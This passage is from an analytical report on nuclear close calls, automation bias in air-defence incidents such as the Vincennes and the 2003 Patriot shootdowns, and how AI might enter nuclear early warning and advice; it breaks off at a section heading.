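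Benoît Pelopidas, one of the four co-authors, has since defined luck more exactly, as cases where controls alone would not have prevented an explosion and something else did. This includes helpful failures of control, such as a subordinate disobeying a mistaken order. The signals officer's reported blocking of B-59's hatch would also count as luck, since nobody had put him there as a safeguard. Pelopidas worries that leaders who mistake luck for control will take bigger risks in the next crisis.

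Clear cases of disobedience are harder to find than the Chatham House wording suggests. The American duty officers of 1980 and the Russian radar crew of 1995 mostly followed their instructions. Petrov rejected his computer's warning, but assessing it was part of his job. The most dramatic story of a refused order, from Okinawa, probably did not happen as its teller describes.

The 13 cases also differ greatly in kind. For four of them, including the 1973 Arab–Israeli war and the 2001–02 Kashmir standoff, Lewis and colleagues list conflict escalation as the only cause. The danger in these cases was that leaders might choose to use nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of how often warning systems or controls fail.

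### Safeguards that worked

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed the alleged nuclear close calls since 1945 and graded them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also criticises nuclear alarmism and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

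Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They wrote that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines' errors. They also pointed out that nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, the conference level that brings in the president.

Both sides therefore consider human judgement important, but they disagree about whether another officer in the same post would have made the same decision. In June 1980, staff at all four command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, which suggests that their training and direct access to the sensors mattered more than who was on shift. But Petrov believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack.

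The lack of a Missile Attack Conference does not show that the barrier to one was strong, because the senators counted only four Threat Assessment Conferences, the level below, in 18 months. If each had had a 50% chance of escalating, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none did. If each had had a 20% chance, that figure would have been about 41%.

The senators also saw problems with the system. Four Air Force commands shared its management, and its computers were bought under the same rules as those used for the military payroll. A typical upgrade took five to seven years. The computers that failed in 1980 were part of a system first planned in 1968 but not brought into service until 1979.

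### Why safeguards can cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. The parts of these technologies affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that people have trouble stopping the sequence. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

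High-reliability theorists were more optimistic. They had studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they thought explained this safety record, including leaders who put safety first, independent backups, constant training and learning from near misses. They also favoured giving authority to the people closest to a danger.

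This last habit is hard to adopt in nuclear command. A junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing, and some nuclear crews can refuse to fire, but no government wants its crews to decide for themselves when to launch. Nuclear forces also cannot learn about nuclear war by trial and error.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* by studying the American nuclear forces. High-reliability theory should have fitted these forces well, because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. But Sagan found near misses that outsiders had not known about. His conference abstract, also called *Limits of safety*, attributes the problem to complexity, tight coupling and the narrow interests of people inside the organisations.

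The June 1980 alarm illustrates tight coupling, because one precaution set off another even after NORAD had judged the data false.

In a complex system, a backup can itself cause new failures. NORAD's line check in 1980 and the sabotage alarm at Volk Field in 1962 were safety measures that produced false alarms. A backup can also fail from the same cause as the system it backs up.

People can weaken a backup by relying on it. If one officer working alone misses 10% of errors, two officers who check independently would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, together they would miss 9%, almost as many as one officer working alone. Something like this happened in August 2007, when a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six cruise missiles that its crew did not know were nuclear-armed. Airmen should have checked the missiles at several points,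 but they assumed they were unarmed.

Sagan also warned that people may respond to a new safeguard by taking more risks. SAC did something similar in 1977, when it tightened control of the Minuteman codes so that it could relax the two-person rule.

Other researchers have tested these ideas on the guarding of nuclear sites. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about how extra guards can reduce security. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, found some evidence of harmful side effects at American nuclear power plants that had tightened security after the attacks of September 2001. But he replied that Sagan's argument, as Sagan accepted, shows only that planners should think carefully about numbers. More guards might still bring a large benefit. Adding an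 independent radar to a warning system likewise needs careful thought but might still bring a large benefit.

In his account of how organisations learn, Sagan claims that they protect themselves by blaming a component or a junior employee. The "wrong tape" story of November 1979 fits this claim because it drew attention away from NORAD's unfunded request for a separate test computer.

NORAD did better after June 1980. Hart and Goldwater report that it did more than replace the chip. It redesigned the message, and technicians checked more than 400 circuits and corrected wiring errors. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip as the cause of the fault. These repairs followed two public embarrassments in a week and a Senate inquiry, so they are weaker evidence that NORAD would have learned as much from a failure that no outsider had noticed.

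Near misses cannot settle the argument between the two theories, because Sagan can treat an incident as an error that almost caused a disaster and a high-reliability theorist can treat the same incident as an error that someone caught. Sagan's verdict was moderate. In the passage Milan reproduces, he attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence.

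In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the lessons of high-reliability research apply to complex, high-risk systems, and propose analysing the safety of the whole system. The Norwegian rocket incident shows why reliability is not enough. The Russian radar worked perfectly, and the alarm arose because a letter had not reached its crew.

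### When people cause the danger

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced exercise at the change of shift. The recorded message for the incoming staff included the word "exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", contrary to the script. One officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, selected the live alert from a menu and confirmed it.

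The other officers on duty understood that it was an exercise, but the Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the software let one person send the alert alone. The agency that sent it learned from the military within minutes that there was no missile, yet the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message for withdrawing an alert. The Pentagon's duty officer had faced a similar gap in the procedures in June 1980.

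The state dismissed the officer, who had reportedly mistaken drills for real events before, and began to require two people to send an alert. The mistake did not affect the nuclear forces, whose own sensors had detected nothing. It could still have been dangerous, because the United States and North Korea had been exchanging nuclear threats for months. North Korean officers might have seen Americans sheltering and concluded that an American attack was about to begin.

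On 9 March 2022, India's air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no warhead and hurt nobody. By Pakistan's account, the flight lasted less than seven minutes. Pakistan could not inspect the missile in flight, and it later complained that India had not warned it immediately. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles.

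India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. In later court filings it said the crew had known that live missiles were still connected to the launcher. One of the officers argued that he had been trained only for maintenance. If he was right, the air force had put an unprepared man in charge of a dangerous task, and dismissing him would not fix that failure.

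Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed wrong with the initial launch. If so, human judgement in Pakistan contained a danger that human judgement across the border had caused.

### How many steps remained?

The competing explanations are easier to judge if we ask the same questions about every incident. How many more things had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon? Did those steps depend on separate evidence? How did a crisis change those steps, or how would one have changed them?

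The number of barriers between a false alarm and nuclear war means little unless we also know how likely each one is to fail. Suppose a false alarm must get past three independent barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. All three will fail once in 1,000 alarms on average. If a crisis raises each failure rate to 50%, the same three barriers will all fail once in eight alarms, or 125 times as often.

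The counts in the table are rough. They leave out the crews who carry out launch orders, because a crew that receives a genuine order cannot tell whether it was based on a false warning.

The table includes another incident from Sagan's book. On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

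| Incident | Steps left before nuclear use | Did they depend on separate evidence? | Effect of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | One or two: the crew readies the torpedo, the captain fires | Hardly; the same exhausted officers had no news from outside | The blockade had led to the hunt and made war believable |
| Volk Field, 1962 | Two: fighters take off, a pilot fires at the wrong aircraft | Partly; a pilot could look at the target but not hear the correction | It had brought nuclear weapons to a makeshift base |
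| U-2 over Chukotka, 1962 | Two: the fighters meet, an American pilot fires | No; one could follow the other within moments | A higher alert had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Three: NORAD confirms the attack, the president is told, the president orders a launch | Partly; the absence of an explosion settled it | Officers already expected missiles from Cuba |
| NORAD, 1979 | Three, as at Moorestown | Yes, at first; the sensors contradicted the display | Intelligence might have counted as a second sign of attack |
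| NORAD, June 1980 | Three, as at Moorestown | Yes, at first; the screens also contradicted each other | SAC's precautions might have alarmed the Soviet Union |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Three: the General Staff accepts the alarm, leaders issue the preliminary command, leaders order a launch | Partly; radar and the wait for explosions would have helped | Leaders might have abandoned their practice of waiting |
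| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Two if Yeltsin opened his briefcase during the alarm, otherwise three | Partly; everyone relied mainly on one radar track | A single missile could have looked like the start of an attack |
| Hawaii, 2018 | At least three: a military command believes the alert, leaders confer, one orders a launch | Yes; military sensors were separate from the state's software | North Korea might have feared an attack |
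| Indian missile, 2022 | At least three: Pakistan strikes back, the fighting grows, a leader orders nuclear use | Weakly; each step would make the next more likely | Pakistan might have assumed that India fired on purpose |

B-59 probably came closest to nuclear use, but the evidence that its crew was about to fire is weak. Firing a nuclear torpedo at a destroyer would not in itself have been a nuclear war. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would still have had to decide how to respond, though with much less room to back down.

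Luck is a better explanation for B-59 than for the American false alarms. B-59 happened to have a calm officer of equal rank to its captain aboard, which the Soviet navy had not arranged for every submarine with a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 and 1980, several American command posts could check sensor data unaffected by the faults, and they quickly recognised the alarms as false. But few people expected a war on those days. The same safeguards might have worked less well in October 1962, because fear would have affected officers, advisers and the president at the same time.

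Sagan's theory explains how the incidents began better than why they ended safely. Tests on live equipment caused the Moorestown alarm and the 1979 NORAD alarm, and safety devices caused the Volk Field alarm and the 1980 NORAD alarm.

### What the record leaves out

Governments keep many incidents secret, and the people responsible have little reason to talk about them. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than the ones they list. Britain and the United States look accident-prone partly because they have released more documents. Few Soviet records are open, and almost nothing is public about incidents in China or North Korea. Andrew Bennett, who has written on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, thinks a fuller list of close calls could at least set a lower bound on the danger.

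Secrecy makes past incidents look less dangerous than they were, but retelling can exaggerate the danger. For example, Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats the doubtful story of Brzezinski's night call as fact. It also reports that in June 1980 aviation officials prepared to order every airliner to land, which Hart and Goldwater do not mention. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) shows that some Russian writers still question the Petrov story.

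Historians also have no accidental nuclear war to compare with the near misses, whereas investigators can compare air crashes with safe flights to learn which precautions matter. If such a war had happened, there might be nobody left to study it, so a long run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an airline.

### Estimates of the probability

President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) quotes this estimate in *The Danger of False Peril* and then asks how serious the threat was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as one in 100. The estimates differ partly because a war need not have become nuclear, and partly because the two men judged the danger differently despite attending the same meetings.

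In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war by multiplying a chain of probabilities. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that a third of such events would start one. He gave such a crisis a 10–50% chance of leading to nuclear use, and gave nuclear use the same chance of leading to full-scale war. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Only the first number is based on a count of past events, and it depends on which events Hellman chose to include.

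Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) considered only false alarms that lead the United States or Russia to launch. They combined the American conference counts with estimates of how often crises occur, how long alarms last and how likely leaders are to fire. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the average estimate of the risk was about 1% a year, with a 90% range of roughly 0.001% to 5%. If they might also launch in calm periods, it was about 2%, with a range of roughly 0.02% to 7%. The ranges are wide mainly because there are no data on what a leader would do, since none is known to have faced the final decision.

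The years without a nuclear war narrow these ranges only a little. If the risk were a constant 5% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be under 2%, so an average that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would be 45%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, although the risks differ tenfold.

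Even a low estimate of the risk of nuclear war may be too high to accept. According to Lewis and colleagues, a US Army office suggested in 1955 that the country could tolerate a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion on its territory. It based this limit on the damage from earthquakes and other natural disasters. Barrett and colleagues' average estimates of the chance of a nuclear war, which could involve hundreds of such explosions, are at least 1,000 times higher.

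## When do people overrule an automated weapon system?

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so the nuclear record has no case in which every safeguard failed. Conventional air defence has several such cases, in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft by mistake. Like nuclear warning crews, air defence crews have to judge uncertain tracks within minutes and rely heavily on computers.

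A person supervising a machine can trust it too much or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, the operator acts on the machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. An officer who dismissed every missile warning would have correctly rejected the false alarm in 1983, but would also reject the warning of a real attack.

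### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis supplied data such as an aircraft's position, speed and altitude, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to decide what it was. The data were largely right, and the crew misread them. Accounts of the incident often get Aegis's role wrong. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter,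 while Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts both accounts.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code in Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Also a code in Mode II, a military mode |
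| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent shortly before firing |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner route and turning to attack |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. One operator had a separate panel that picked up identification signals only from an area he selected by hand. He selected the area around the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move it with the plane for almost 90 seconds, so the panel was still picking up signals from the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, so the operator announced an F-14, and someone added the label to the ship's large display.

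The senior air-defence officer could have checked the altitude at a glance on the console in front of him, but he accepted another operator's shouted reports of a descent. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them". The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

Captain William Rogers had little time to check anything himself. He learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he was also directing the gun battle. When an officer suggested that it might be an airliner, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held back until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The delay made his information worse, because the false reports that the aircraft was descending reached him after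 it had come within 15 miles.

The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, counts seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the international one. The ship's crew sent none on the air traffic control frequencies, which the pilot was using.

It is still unclear why anyone reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought the operator might have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. Cox attributes the report to a change in track numbers instead. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him it was descending.

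The investigators found no mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, but their timeline gives Cox's version some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up track number 4474, which then belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, the data were still accurate, but the system made it easy to call up the wrong aircraft.

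The frigate Sides was 18 miles away and had less advanced radar than the Vincennes. Cox writes that its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing gradually and emitting no fighter radar signals, and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own. His deference to Aegis is closer to automation bias than the mistakes on the Vincennes, where officers trusted one another's reports over the machine's data.

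The inquiry found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. General George Crist, the regional commander, censured the air-defence officer for passing on unchecked reports, but the defense secretary withdrew the censure. Crist thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered.

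Captains had also become readier to fire after May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark in error and its crew did not fire on the aircraft. New rules then emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The investigators listed the attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

Rogers had created some of the time pressure himself. Cox reports that Rogers had taken the Vincennes into Iranian waters, against standing orders, to pursue the gunboats. The Navy initially kept this out of the published report, and Rogers later received a medal for his tour of duty. Other officers thought his aggressiveness had created the emergency in which he had to decide.

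### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system wrongly identified them as threats. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes Patriot's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

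Patriot's designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley and others advised against using the automatic mode against aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

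In March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were defending themselves and fired, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

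The Patriot crew also lacked a good independent check. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had apparently lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The American inquiry blamed this failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry also criticised Patriot's settings, which classified too many kinds of flight path as those of anti-radiation missiles. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

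After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that the system could not fire at once and they could check a target again. This precaution failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so readying the launchers let them fire. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

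An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

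The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, and Patriot shot down aircraft on two of them. That is about one mission in 20,000, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. Real attacks were rare, as they are in nuclear warning, so even a very small error rate made mistakes a sizeable share of engagements.

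The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that Patriot misclassified targets in tests before the war, but that this information was never included in the crews' training. He had also warned about the automatic mode in 1992. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training.

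The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented more friendly-fire deaths, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

People who supervise a reliable machine get little practice in catching its errors and have little reason to expect any. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army briefing in July 2003 found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied"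 (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

Experimental evidence also supports this paradox. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine misidentifies one target in 100 and a well-practised supervisor catches 90% of the errors. One error in 1,000 decisions gets through. If a better machine misidentifies one target in 10,000 and its out-of-practice supervisor catches only 10% of the errors, about one error in 11,000 decisions gets through.

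This becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the better machine is used in more crowded airspace and again misidentifies one target in 100, its unpractised supervisor will miss nine errors per 1,000 targets, nine times as many as in the first case. Something similar happened with Patriot, whose crews had learned to trust it against missiles and then had to use it among thousands of friendly aircraft.

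Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but he wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

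The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. Respondents to the full survey changed their answers more often when the advice came from a source described as thoroughly tested. The results also resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

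The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, only when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch in response to correct AI advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

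The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, whereas the young people in the public sample changed theirs almost equally often either way.

The reason for the gap is less clear. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public only 52%, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, none of which predicted who would make the error. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

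The researchers interpret the last row of the table as evidence that algorithm aversion is common, but the figure is probably too high. The 516 rounds are about equal to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice. A cadet who was right from the start had no reason to switch, but the study would count keeping that answer as aversion.

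The experiment provides little evidence about how crews behave under fire. Nobody was tired or in danger, no superior was waiting for an answer, and no colleague was shouting false reports. There were only ten rounds, and the advice was wrong in about half of them, so the study could not test how months of working with a nearly perfect machine affect vigilance. It also could not measure errors of omission. The participants were cadets, and experienced officers might do better or worse.

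### What favours a sound override

Five conditions help to explain why Petrov rejected a false alarm while the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries fired.

| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent source of evidence | Partly: a separate picture, but from the same satellites | Yes, but the crew did not use it | Very little | Several cases |
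| Knowledge of how the system fails | Yes | Not enough to question the military code | No; the test results had not reached crews | Cases and some experimental data |
| Time | About 15 minutes until radar could help | Less than four minutes for the captain | About one minute for the Tornado | A few cases |
| Authority to refuse | Yes; assessing alarms was his job | Yes, for the captain | Yes, but in automatic mode doing nothing meant firing | A few cases |
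| No punishment for refusing | No; he received a reprimand | Not tested | Not tested | Indirect, from single cases |

Access to independent evidence is the best-supported explanation for why people overrule a system, because it also helped American officers resolve the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But such evidence helps only if people check it and share it. The USS Vincennes had accurate altitude data on its consoles, and the crew of the USS Sides reached the right conclusion but did not pass it on. A habit of doubting machines would not have helped on the Vincennes, because the sound decision there was to trust the machine over the crew's reports.

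Petrov's knowledge of the warning system made him suspicious of it, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs. In the West Point experiment, cadets relied less on advice from a source that was still being tested. The experiment does not show that general knowledge of AI protects people from automation bias, and knowing how a particular system fails is probably more useful.

More time helps only if better information arrives before the deadline. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes received false reports while they waited. Crews also still run out of time. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders recognised the danger too late to prevent the incident.

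Authority is also of limited use if operators do not understand what their orders will do. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to be ready had the authority to hold fire and thought he was doing so.

The evidence on punishment is the weakest. Petrov was reprimanded only afterwards, so his case cannot show whether the threat of punishment would have changed his decision. The Russian radar crew in 1995 reportedly passed on its warning partly because it feared blame for staying silent. The Army board's proposed reprimand created the opposite pressure, since it would have punished an officer for failing to stop a launch. Officers who expect blame for only one kind of mistake have a reason to risk the other.

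## What does AI change in nuclear warning and advice?

Computers have sorted missile warnings since the Cold War, and the NORAD failures of 1979 and 1980 happened in machines that followed fixed rules. In machine learning, the basis of most current AI, engineers instead give a program many examples, and it derives its own rules from them. It can therefore pick up patterns that nobody described in advance, but even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained mainly on text, and they can answer questions and draft plans.

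### Where AI could enter

The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former US officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, in the Pentagon's use of AI, nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Nearly all public information about AI in nuclear command concerns the United States.

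In sensor processing, AI would help decide whether a flash or a radar track is a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is probably a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks.

In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to "cut through the confusion of missile defense", as Peck (2026) put it in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The request came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for software that can fuse satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports into one picture and display it within five seconds of the data arriving.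 The software must also be able to feed automated command systems directly, and its alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or full automation. Companies had until 24 September to reply, so the request is not evidence that the Pentagon already has such software.

The request covers missile threats in general, but a tool bought for conventional war could still end up handling nuclear warnings. The Pentagon's plan to link all its forces in one command network relies on AI to interpret incoming data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command into that network, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

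The armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis. Scharre and Depp report that it supported analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Such assessments could also affect nuclear warning. NORAD once gave strategic intelligence as much weight as satellites or radars, so a mistaken report that an enemy was preparing to attack could make a false alarm more convincing.

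AI can also help commanders plan their options. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool, though not one for nuclear planning. A president who has a minute to hear the options depends heavily on the people or software that drew up the list.

The clearest reported use of AI inside nuclear command is protecting its communications networks against cyberattack, where Scharre and Depp mention progress. This seems less dangerous than using AI to interpret warnings, but a security program that wrongly blocked a genuine order would cause a failure on the "always" side.

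There is no public evidence that any state has given AI the launch decision, and most nuclear states have said that humans will keep it. Even enthusiasts for AI in nuclear command usually oppose handing over that decision. In the *PONI Live Debate* at CSIS, a Washington research institute, one speaker thought AI suitable for nearly all of nuclear command except the automated release of weapons. The rules for other uses are less clear. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

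### Fewer false alarms and more time

Agahi writes that AI could expose a false alarm by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or by finding odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. Ordinary software, without AI, would have caught the June 1980 error if it had compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data. Machine learning might have helped more in September 1983. A program trained on sunlight reflected from clouds could have marked the Soviet satellite's signal as doubtful, provided its training examples included that rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

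In the earlier example of satellite false alarms, an alarm on a crisis day had an 11% chance of being genuine. If AI removed nine in ten false alarms without missing any more attacks, that chance would rise to 55%. On a calm day, it would rise only from 0.012% to 0.12%, so officers would still need a second sensor.

AI can also compare more sensors at once than a watch crew can. This would be most useful when there are many launches to sort, as in recent wars. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that this ability matters less against an enemy with a small arsenal, which produces less data.

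The hope that AI will give leaders more time is harder to support. In Marsh's model, labelling a launch as a threat and assessing it took a minute in total, so AI could save at most a minute there. Waiting for radar took longer, and software cannot shorten that wait because the missile must first rise above the horizon. Much of the remaining time is spent reaching the president and advisers by telephone. AI might shorten the briefing, but a government could use the time saved to call the president earlier, with worse information.

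### What the machine has never seen

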